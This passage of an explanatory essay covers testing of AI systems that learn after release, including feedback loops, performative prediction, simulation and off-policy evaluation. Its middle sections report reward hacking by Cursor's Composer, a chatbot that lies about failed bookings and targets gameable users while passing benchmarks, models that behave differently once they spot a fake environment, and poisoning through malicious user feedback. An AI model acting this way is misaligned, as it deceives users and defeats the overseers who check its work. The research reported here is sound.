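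The same thing happened with images. The researchers gave a network thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did no better than a simple linear model. Remedies that helped in both the robot and image experiments included penalizing large weights and repeatedly resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values. Several popular training techniques made the problem worse.

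Later work makes the picture less alarming for large models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each full cycle, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually got slower at it. The smallest ones declined from the second cycle on, and a model with 83 million parameters only after the seventh. Their fitted formula for the onset is

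T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token language blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens of text. The effects were small, and this was ordinary pretraining with no rewards involved.

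How abruptly the data changes also matters. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next. When they blended each task into the following one, networks kept much more of their ability to learn, which is encouraging for products whose users change slowly. But abrupt switching can't be the whole explanation for the decline, because the robot failed on an unchanging floor, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw a decline when they mixed all eight languages together from the start. Dohare and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning the data shifts even in a fixed environment, because the policy that produces it keeps changing.

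### A year of nightly updates

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) reports one of the few experiments that follow a language model through months of learning from its users. The model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, had to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day it attempted 30 shopping requests, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night the system fine-tuned a small set of added weights on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted as good. Each morning the model was tested on 50 requests that it never trained on, with scores from 0 to 100. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives" across two benchmarks, lasting from 14 days to a year.

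In five of the year-long runs, the model judged its own attempts, reviewing each one along with the user's comments. These runs started at a score of about 15, rose to an average of 52 around day 6, and fell back to about 15 by day 14. They ended the year at an average of 5, with three of the five at zero. A parallel run that learned only from attempts with a good true outcome reached 64 by day 14 and ended the year at 61. Nightly training therefore worked for a year in the one run of this kind, but it needed a judge with information that a deployed system usually lacks.

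Another experiment shows how much can depend on the first night. Its judge was a separate frozen model that read the user's reaction, and its simulated users were more lifelike, including in being polite about failure. Five runs used the same code and starting model but drew different tasks and user reactions at random. After two weeks, two scored 55 and 57. The other three had fallen to between 0 and 3 on day 1 and never recovered. On the first night, each of those three had learned from between one and three attempts in which the model bought nothing and the user thanked it for trying.

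Kongsilp then built a stricter judge that ignored unclear reactions. Four of the five runs that used it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, not far below the 63 scored by the runs that learned from true outcomes. Someone who tested this learning rule for two weeks would probably have been satisfied. By day 60 the same four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22 for reasons Kongsilp doesn't know, although failed attempts made up at most 10% of what they learned from.

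The model had a narrow skill to learn. Before training, it completed a purchase in only 19% of exam tasks, and most of what it learned was to press the buy button. The runs that collapsed had stopped buying. A second benchmark, τ²-bench, covers customer service, which is a broader job, and the customer can't see whether the agent has really changed the booking. Three runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% of exam tasks to 4% in 30 days, because in 80% of the conversations they learned from, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. Runs that learned only from true successes also fell, from 23% to 13%. They improved at airline requests, which supplied most of their successes, and got worse at telecom requests, which they never practised.

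The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and the users are simulated. The training is also closer to supervised fine-tuning on a filtered set of attempts than to strict reinforcement learning, and the forgetting research suggests this makes it more fragile. Three bad examples would do less harm to a larger model that learns from thousands of users at once. The scores wouldn't apply to Composer, but the experiments show that a learning rule can appear to work for days or weeks before it fails.

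### Does validation have to wait until the end?

For the question Oralytics set out to answer, Trella and colleagues are largely right that validation has to wait until the trial is over. Analysts needed to see how participants responded to find out whether the later policies sent useful prompts.

The claim that testing the starting model reveals little about later versions is too broad, because some safeguards are meant to work whatever the algorithm goes on to learn. Engineers can test these before the first participant joins, as the team's preparations show. The team ran a pilot with ten people before the main trial. It also built a simple fallback policy that would send prompts with a fixed probability of 50% if any step in choosing them failed. Every schedule covered the full 70 days, so participants would still get prompts if their phones lost contact with the server. Staff checked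 every day whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts. A company can likewise test each checkpoint as it appears, without waiting for the product to be withdrawn.

The claim is too optimistic in another respect, because after a trial analysts can evaluate only the policies that ran. Zhang and colleagues showed that repeating the trial could produce different ones.

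## How do feedback loops change what the system learns?

In a feedback loop, a system's actions change the data it then learns from. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, chance alone led repeated trials to different policies. A feedback loop can push the policy in the same direction at every update, and it often starts only after the release test, when real people begin to use the system.

### Outcomes the system never sees

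Once the message app stopped using message B, it got no more data that could correct its mistake. The same can happen to a more capable system, because use tends to correct overestimates but can leave underestimates in place indefinitely. A simpler version of Tab might estimate the chance that a programmer will accept each suggestion and show only those above 25%. Programmers would accept either of two kinds of suggestion 40% of the time, but the model starts with estimates of 60% for the first and 15% for the second. It shows the first kind, and rejections soon bring that estimate down to 40%. It never shows the second kind, so it gets no data to correct the 15% estimate.

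An engineer who checked this model against its log would find nothing wrong, because the log would contain only the first kind of suggestion, for which the estimate is now accurate. A test set taken from the log would also contain only that kind.

The real Tab chooses with some randomness, so it would occasionally show the second kind, but it could be slow to learn from the result. As before, the average reward is q(p − 0.25) for a suggestion shown with probability q and accepted with probability p. Suppose the network produces q by passing a number z through an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The slope of the reward as z rises is

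q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

When p is 40%, the slope is 0.0375 at q = 0.5 but only about 0.0015 at q = 0.01. A policy that has almost stopped showing a suggestion therefore learns that it should show it about 25 times more slowly than a policy that shows it half the time.

Recommender systems have the same problem on a large scale. In a 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2018 report that over 70% of YouTube views came from recommended videos. A system trained on those views would learn mostly about videos that earlier versions had chosen.

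*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a medical example. A model trained on patient records rated people with asthma as less at risk from pneumonia. These patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively, and the records didn't show how they would have done with ordinary care. The model could still have scored well on held-out records, since doctors had given the asthma patients in those records extra care too. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed less care, it would have taken away the extra treatment that led to the good outcomes.

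### When people respond to the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. The quantity that matters is the model's average error on that data, which the paper calls performative risk:

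PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case and ℓ is the model's error on it. A test before release uses the same error measure, but its cases come from the world as it was before the model was deployed.

Companies usually deal with a shift in their data by retraining. Suppose a video app predicts how many minutes a day people will spend watching cookery videos, and promotes the videos more when the prediction is higher. People watch for 10 minutes a day without promotion, and each predicted minute adds ε minutes. If the company always retrains to match the latest average, then

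θ(next) = 10 + εθ

Starting from a prediction of 0 with ε = 0.5, the next predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, and they approach 20. With ε = 1.2, they are 10, 22 and 36.4, and they keep growing until a limit outside the formula, such as the length of the day, stops them.

Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between any two predictions by ε, so the predictions converge when ε is below 1. On the day of release, the two apps would look identical, because people watch each for 10 minutes and a model that predicts 10 minutes is right. To measure ε, the company would have to act on different predictions and see how viewing time changes.

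Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call D ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some amount never moves the data by more than ε times that amount. (They measure the movement of the data by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.) Repeated retraining converges to a single model if

ε < γ/β

where γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes. For squared error in the app example, both are 2, so the threshold is 1. At or above the threshold, retraining can fail to settle.

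People's responses can also change too abruptly for any ε to bound. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever as the model is retrained. A traffic app's predictions would alternate in a similar way if every driver avoided a road it predicted would be busy.

The paper also tests retraining on a simulated bank, using credit records from about 18,000 people. The simulated applicants could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and failed to converge when they were easy enough to change. The theorem's condition seems stricter than necessary in practice. When the bank took a single gradient step per round instead of retraining fully, the model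 still converged in the cases where features were harder to change, although none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that method.

The theorem doesn't directly cover neural networks, whose loss usually isn't strongly convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depends on the model's predictions instead of its weights. This is sensible, since users never see the weights. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes people respond smoothly to the model and doesn't model what they want. A company can therefore use the framework without knowing why its users respond, but it still has to measure how strongly they do.

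A model may have changed people's behavior a great deal even when retraining it no longer has any effect. Once viewing reaches 20 minutes, retraining the video app's model makes no difference, but people are watching twice as much as they would without the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a model from the effect of retraining it, and points out that the original framework leaves out the world with no model. An engineer who only compared each version of the app with the previous one would see the effect shrink to zero as viewing approached its peak.

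The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever it is in use. But people form habits, so if a company restored an old model, users might not return to their old behaviour. Behdin and colleagues make a similar point about recommenders, whose repeated suggestions can change what users like.

Seasons, competitors and news also change behaviour, so the cause of a shift is hard to find. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats detecting drift in live data that a system itself caused as a research problem. On large platforms, the cause may be hard to establish even years later. Gilbert and colleagues ask whether political instability comes from the mere presence of conspiracy videos on Facebook or from the metric the company chose to optimize, and leave the question open.

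### When changing users improves the score

A model can sometimes get a better score by making people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their numbers can also describe clicks on headlines. Suppose one group of readers clicks on a headline 70% of the time and another 30%, and that acting on a prediction pushes the click rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. Retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which are accurate. But predictions of about 83% and 17% have a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although the true click rates are then about 77% and 23%. The exaggerated predictions make readers' behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

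Ordinary retraining doesn't detect these exaggerated predictions, because each round takes the data as given. Krueger and colleagues investigated what would lead a learner to exploit its influence. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's input data caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm reduces collisions. They were concerned with cases in which designers want good predictions but the system changes its users instead.

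One of their tests is a game in which an agent either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The designers set the algorithm to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect. An agent that cooperates is trading current reward for later reward, much as a recommender might get fewer clicks today in order to make its users more predictable.

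Plain policy gradient learners almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the reward was the same. Learners that had been cooperating were collecting the benefits at selection time, so the procedure tended to copy them.

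Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs even without a selection step. It usually repeated its previous action, so most of its cooperation came just after it had cooperated. The algorithm then credited the current action with a reward produced by the previous one.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article increased the user's interest in similar articles, and users who didn't like what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%, so a weak learner might pass a test that a stronger version would fail.

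The researchers tried to fix this by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender. The researchers programmed the users' responses, so the experiment doesn't measure how large these effects are on a real platform. It does show that a selection step can change what a system learns even if the reward stays the same.

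Companies often choose between versions of a learning system by comparing their results. For example, staff might run several versions of a recommender for a month and keep the one with the best figures, which is roughly a manual form of what population-based training does automatically. Gilbert and colleagues call this kind of process "human-driven RL", and a test of the learning algorithm alone would miss it.

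### Composer's two reward hacks

An online learner can also learn to exploit gaps in its reward. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of this reward hacking in Composer, Cursor's coding agent.

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts could never receive a negative reward.

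Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an attempt discarded because of a broken call in effect earns 0. The algorithm never trains on the broken call, so it can't reinforce that call directly. But it makes the actions that led to failure less likely, and because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the broken call becomes more likely. Cursor's engineers fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, making a genuine attempt the better choice again. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

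In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognize because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so any one question could be reasonable. Without a change, the reward would have sharply reduced the rate of editing. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate.

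Both hacks depended on details of the live system, such as which examples it discarded and how it scored edits. A test with different scoring code might not have had the same gaps. A careful reviewer might have spotted the discard rule before launch, but would also have had to guess what the model would learn from it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users increases the risk of reward hacking but makes it harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real programmers are less forgiving because they need working code. Each attempted hack therefore becomes, in effect, a bug report.

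This argument is reasonable for code, because a programmer can often tell when code doesn't work. But Cursor also says that raising the reward improves the model if the reward captures what users want, and both hacks occurred because the reward didn't. Cursor's account of the editing problem also doesn't mention complaints from users. A programmer who gets one unnecessary question can't see that the model is editing less often for everyone.

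### When users reward what harms them

Cursor's argument is weaker if users can't see a failure, or if they like an answer that harms them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked to users, and the researchers then trained it to make replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely.

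In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

In another experiment, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drug use. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that the gameable users were gullible, but the effect persisted without that hint.

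Standard tests missed this. With 2% of users gameable, the model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from the original model's. If an evaluator instead read 100 randomly chosen conversations, on average two would involve a gameable user, and there is a 13% chance that none would (0.98¹⁰⁰). An evaluator who wrote the test conversations and left out the cues the model had learned to use might find nothing even in a million of them. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers check the model on the kinds of conversations it trained on, but outside evaluators usually don't have these.

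Adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it raised benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

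These results show what can happen if some users reward harm, but they don't measure how many real users do so. The researchers wrote the rules for the simulated feedback and acknowledge that one setting was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those models also date from 2024.

There is some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, from the same year, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who rated their answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) points to an example outside experiments, the sycophancy that OpenAI disclosed after its GPT-4o update of April 2025. In Kongsilp's more recent customer-service simulation, most of the conversations the model learned from were ones in which it had failed but the customer had thanked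 it. User feedback seems most trustworthy when people can check the result themselves and will soon suffer the consequences if it is wrong. Programmers are often in that position, but someone seeking advice about an addiction may not be.

### False feedback from outsiders

Some people may give misleading feedback on purpose. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who wants the learner to favour an inferior option and can alter rewards before the learner receives them. The paper proves that the attacker can make two common bandit algorithms choose this option almost all the time, while the total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. That logarithm increases by only half when the number of decisions rises from 10,000 to a million.

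The attacker needs to alter few rewards because the learner rarely chooses the better options once they look worse than the target. The learner therefore collects little data that could correct its false estimates of those options.

This attacker can see every action and reward and can change any reward by any amount, as someone with access to a company's data pipeline might. Ordinary users control only their own feedback. But *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) points out that in many services the rewards come from users, so malicious users can submit false ones without breaking into the system.

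Hillel and colleagues tested what such users could do to a language model. Their simulated attackers could only write prompts and rate the replies. The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters and 2,000 training examples, 10% of them from attackers. With the more effective of two approaches, the model endorsed a false claim about a fictional animal on 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%.

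Diluting the malicious examples gave little protection. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, not their share of the data. The researchers attribute this to the malicious examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones are mostly about other subjects and don't counteract them. If this holds at larger scales, a large user base would offer less protection than it seems to.

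The effects were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The false news and the fictional animal had no effect on open-ended answers in the standard experiments. Even when attackers supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions, perhaps because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make it more likely. Rates were also lower under DPO, another common training method, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers, although Hillel and colleagues describe the results as comparable.

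The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who used that test to approve an update would have approved the poisoned model. A test for the false claim would have detected the poisoning, but the developer would have needed to know which claim to test. The experiments used small open models without defences, so they don't show how well the attack would work on a commercial product with its own safeguards.

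Defences exist, but they have drawbacks. For one of the algorithms that Jun and colleagues studied, an attacker needs to change the rewards only a little in total because exploration declines over time. If the algorithm kept exploring at a constant rate, as Oralytics did, their upper limit on the total change needed would grow in proportion to the number of decisions, but a fixed share of users would keep getting options with lower estimated rewards. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020) describes another bandit algorithm that withstands altered rewards, but only up to a limited total amount of manipulation.

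A company could limit how many ratings it accepts from each account. Attackers would then need more accounts, but the company would also lose feedback from its most active legitimate users. It could throw out ratings that disagree with the majority, but this might discard ratings from specialists who notice errors most people miss. Staff could review suspicious feedback by hand, but they would have little time if the system updated as often as Tab.

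## What can simulation show before release?

Before release, developers can test the learning rule, though not the policies it will later produce. They build a simulated deployment, let the system learn in it from the first day to the last, and repeat this many times with different random draws. These simulated lifetimes produce different policies, and the developers study how widely the policies vary and how many are bad.

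Designers of health apps often have no better option than simulation. According to *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), theories of behaviour change are rarely detailed enough to predict the long-term effects of two similar algorithms. Designers could try many variants on real users, but this is expensive, and people who get a poor variant may suffer for it.

### Running a whole lifetime

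Engineers first need a model of how users or machines respond to the system. They fit this model to data from an earlier product, a pilot or a trial. Where the data has gaps, they ask specialists for a range of plausible values.

Developers then decide what to vary between simulated lifetimes. They might vary the strength of people's responses, which may be hard to estimate accurately from the earlier data. They might also vary drift, since people get tired of messages and machines wear out. Behdin and colleagues recommend simulating drift during development, along with altered rewards and skewed observations. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a policy trained in advance and then frozen failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

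The simulation should also include late and missing data, since step counts in HeartSteps had both problems. Some simulated users should lie, because Hillel and colleagues found that a few malicious examples can mislead a model.

The engineers then run many lifetimes from the same starting policy, with a different random seed each time. They should use the product's own code for rewards, updates and data handling, because a cleaner copy written for the simulator might lack the faults they are looking for. Each lifetime should last as long as the real deployment. In Kongsilp's shopping experiments, the learning rule with the stricter judge was doing well in four of five runs after two weeks, and all four had declined badly by day 60.

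Finally, they report the worst runs and the share of runs that broke a limit, as well as the average. Kongsilp's five runs with the earlier judge averaged about 23 after two weeks, but none scored close to that.

### What 300 clean runs are worth

Suppose a developer simulates 300 lifetimes, checks every policy along the way, and finds that no policy breaks a safety limit. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 test episodes, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of lifetimes would include a policy that breaks it (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). Unlike a test of the starting model, this result covers the later policies too.

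Smaller batches of runs give much weaker bounds. Five lifetimes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 100 with a rate of up to 3%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to worlds drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. In the video app from the previous section, retraining settles down only if ε, the extra viewing caused by each predicted minute, is below 1. If the engineers assume that ε lies between 0 and 0.9, every lifetime they simulate will settle down, however many they run, even if the true value is 1.2 and retraining will diverge in the real app.

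Even a simulator that includes dangerous worlds may sample them too rarely. If one world in 200 has enough hostile users to ruin the learner, there is a 22% chance that 300 simulated lifetimes will include none of these worlds (0.995³⁰⁰). It is safer to run a batch of lifetimes for each dangerous condition and report each batch separately.

Developers can also mislead themselves by testing one learning rule after another until one passes. A rule that fails in 1% of lifetimes has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. If a team tests ten equally bad rules on separate batches, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The team should therefore test the rule it selects on a fresh batch before quoting the bound.

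Large models also require a lot of computation to simulate. At its fastest reported pace, Composer would receive 1,752 updates a year, so simulating 300 year-long lifetimes would take 525,600 updates. Jackson and colleagues report that each update uses billions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). Even at one billion tokens per update, the simulation would need more than 500 trillion. A company would have to use a smaller model, shorter lifetimes or far fewer runs, each of which would weaken the evidence.

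### The Oralytics test bed

The calculation takes far less computation for a model with only a few coefficients. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* describes how the Oralytics team compared six candidate algorithms before its trial. The team simulated 100 trials for each algorithm in each of four environments, or 2,400 trials in total, each with 72 participants and 140 decisions per participant.

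The team built the simulator from the data of ROBAS 2, an earlier study that recorded the brushing of 32 people for 28 days. Participants didn't brush in about 40% of the brushing windows. The team first fitted one model to everyone, but the simulated users were too alike, so they fitted a separate model to each person. For each simulated trial, they drew 72 users from the 32, with repeats.

ROBAS 2 sent no messages, so its data could not show their effects, and the team had to choose plausible ones. It assumed that a message would matter about as much, on average, as things like the time of day or how long someone had brushed the day before. The effect was the same for everyone in two of the environments and varied between people in the other two. Within each pair, one environment had stable brushing habits and the other had habits that changed over the study. For the changing habits, the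 team stretched the 28 days of data to cover the trial's 70 days.

The simulations addressed two design decisions. The first was whether to predict brushing time with a linear formula or a "zero-inflated" model, which allows for the many sessions with no brushing. The second was how many participants should share an algorithm. A separate algorithm for each person could be more personalized, but a shared one would have more data to learn from.

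The table gives the average brushing time in seconds in the environment with stable habits and varying message effects.

| Participants sharing an algorithm | Linear model | Zero-inflated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 100.5 |
| All 72 | 101.3 | 100.8 |

The linear model shared by all users performed best in all four environments. It also performed best for the users who brushed least, measured at the 25th percentile. The team had expected the zero-inflated model to perform best because it matched the data better. They suggest that it did worse because it had more parameters to learn from little data.

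Sharing the linear model gained about four seconds, which is strong evidence for sharing because the standard error of each average was about 0.6 seconds. There is weaker evidence for choosing the linear model over the shared zero-inflated model, since its lead was between 0.5 and 0.7 seconds in the four environments, which chance could easily explain. But the team also preferred the linear model because its updates have an exact formula, while the other model's updates need a slower and less stable approximation.

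These results compare averages over 100 trials, so they don't show how bad the worst trials were. A standard error of 0.6 seconds implies a standard deviation of about 6 seconds across trials. Some of that variation comes from which users the simulator happened to draw, and some from what the algorithm learned.

The team also found a problem with some early simulations, in which it had based the algorithm's starting estimates on the ROBAS 2 data. The algorithm did well without learning much, because the team had built the simulated environment from the same 32 people's data.

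The trial kept the linear model and shared policy from the 2022 simulations but changed the reward. The simulated algorithms maximized brushing time, capped at 180 seconds, with no penalty for frequent prompts. The trial added such a penalty, and the simulations couldn't show whether it was the right size.

### Tuning for a future that hasn't happened

A learning rule has settings, called hyperparameters, such as how far each update moves the weights and how often the system explores. Developers must choose these before release, and simulation makes it tempting to choose them after seeing which worked best.

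In *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) criticize how researchers commonly choose a program's settings. With an Atari program, for example, researchers run each candidate for 200 million frames, pick the best, and then report its results over 200 million frames. In effect, they run the program for its full lifetime several times and keep the settings that turned out well, which no developer can do with a real deployment.

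The paper tested two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC, in environments that run without a natural end or change over time. When the researchers tuned over the agent's whole lifetime, the standard algorithms did as well as those designed for continual learning, so the experiment couldn't distinguish them. When they tuned on only part of the lifetime, the continual-learning algorithms did better.

A 2024 version of the paper calls the alternative protocol "k-percent evaluation". The researchers tune the settings on the first k percent of the system's lifetime, then fix them and let the system learn for the rest. In Jelly Bean World, a simulated environment that changes at intervals, they tuned on the first 300,000 of 1.5 million steps. In other environments, they used only the first 1%.

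Mesbahi and colleagues found that agents tuned for a short period could learn faster at first than agents tuned for their whole lifetime, but then got worse quickly. Short tuning favours settings that produce quick results. In Jelly Bean World, for example, DQN ended up with a learning rate ten times the default. In a pole-balancing task, the agent tuned on 1% of its lifetime explored a tenth as much as the agent tuned on all of it. The researchers got more robust settings by comparing candidates on their worst run, which tended to favour slower learning and more exploration.

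None of the several remedies tested for the decline worked best everywhere. A penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting values was the most effective remedy for DQN in Jelly Bean World. The same penalty made things worse for SAC on a simulated four-legged robot that had to switch from walking to running. Another remedy did well in Jelly Bean World until the environment's third change and then collapsed, so a developer who stopped testing before that change would have had no reason to reject it.

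The experiments used small networks and simple tasks, usually with 10 runs for the final comparison, so they don't show which remedy a commercial product should use. But a company can use the same protocol. If it expects a month of pilot data, it can tune on one simulated month, fix the settings, and count the failures over the remaining simulated years.

### Where the simulator and the world differ

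The simulator's errors affect every simulated lifetime, so simulating more lifetimes doesn't make the results more realistic. Behdin and colleagues describe such errors in robotics. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure precisely and can change as parts wear. Rendered images differ from camera images. Real motors may respond slightly later than simulated ones, and real sensors are noisier.

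Engineers partly address this by varying the simulated physics during training, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. Better methods have also reduced the need for real data. Behdin and colleagues cite 2019 work that cut the number of real grasps needed to train a robot from 580,000 to 5,000, though the robot still needed some real-world training.

Behdin and colleagues see this gap as a reason to let systems keep learning after release, since a robot could then correct its designers' wrong estimates of friction. This is reasonable, but learning after release also makes the simulated evidence less useful. The robot would learn from data that the simulator failed to predict, so it could arrive at policies that never appeared in any simulated lifetime.

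Software is easier to simulate than a robot's surroundings. Cursor trains Composer in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues say reinforcement learning works so well for code partly because accurate environments are easy to build. They find it harder to simulate the programmer who gives Composer its instructions. They consider models that imitate users promising but argue that these models always introduce some error, which is why they find learning from real users attractive.

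The choice of simulated users can determine the result. Kongsilp's model collapsed in three runs because polite simulated users thanked it for failed shopping trips. If those users had complained instead, the same learning rule might have looked safe. Past data may not show which kind of user to expect, because the people in a new deployment can differ substantially from those in an earlier one, as Gazi and colleagues point out. Health technology and social habits can also change within a few years.

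A simulation can also mislead if a model behaves differently in it than with users. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, said that models in training can sometimes work out that they are in a fake environment and then try tricks that earn a higher reward there. He gave no figures for how often this happens, so his remark is evidence that the problem exists but not of how large it is.

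If Cassano is right, simulated lifetimes could make a learner look either worse or better than it would be after release. It might spend its simulated year learning tricks that don't work on real users, so its failures would be weak evidence about the product. Or it might behave well only in the simulator. Running more seeds wouldn't help, because every run would contain the same clues that the environment is fake.

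### Which failures simulation finds

Simulation is good at finding faults that engineers can detect without an accurate model of people. They can build a simple simulated world where they already know the right answer and check that the system learns it. For example, Cursor's simplified reward for Tab is meant to make the model show suggestions only when they have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. If a typo changed the penalty for a rejection from −0.25 to −0.20, the threshold would fall to about 21% (0.20/0.95). Testing with simulated programmers who accept 23% of suggestions would expose the error, because the model would learn to show suggestions it should hold back.

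A simple simulation would expose the bug that made MiWaves get the time of day wrong. If simulated users responded to prompts only in the evening, the faulty algorithm would fail to learn this. Composer's first reward hack came from a rule that discarded invalid tool calls. A simulation with the same rule and some very hard tasks could have revealed the hack, even without realistic users.

Long simulated runs can also reveal instability. Working entirely in simulation, Dohare and colleagues found that their walking robot's performance collapsed, but they had to keep training it well past its peak to see this.

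Mistakes also do less harm in simulation, where a bad attempt wastes some computing time instead of giving a customer a bad answer. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for Composer's training, explained in the interview published by Sequoia Capital that a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times in simulation, while a live user provides one attempt. If the model succeeds half the time, 16 attempts measure its success rate to within about 25 percentage points, and 128 attempts to within about 9.

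Simulation is much worse at finding failures that depend on how people really behave. Williams and colleagues put gameable users into their simulation and discovered that their chatbot would target them. A team that hadn't thought of such users would have seen no problem. The Oralytics team knew it had no data on how people would respond to messages, since nobody in ROBAS 2 had received one. It could simulate a hundred trials for each effect it considered plausible, but it couldn't find out which effect was real until it sent messages to people.

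## What can logged data show about a policy that has never run?

Unlike the Oralytics team, a company with a product already in use has logs of how real people responded to the product's actions, but an old policy chose those actions. Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered by one policy to estimate how another would perform.

Checking how often a new policy agrees with the successful actions in the log is not enough to show how well it would perform. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, a model trained without correcting for which actions the old policy tended to choose was better at reproducing logged actions that had led to high returns. However, it did worse on estimates of how well it would perform if it chose the actions itself.

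### Reweighting the log

In the message app from earlier, message A works 50% of the time and message B works 60% of the time. Suppose the old policy sent each message half the time, and the company is considering a new policy that sends B 90% of the time. In a typical log of 1,000 decisions, A worked 250 times out of 500 and B worked 300 times out of 500, so the old policy's success rate was 55%.

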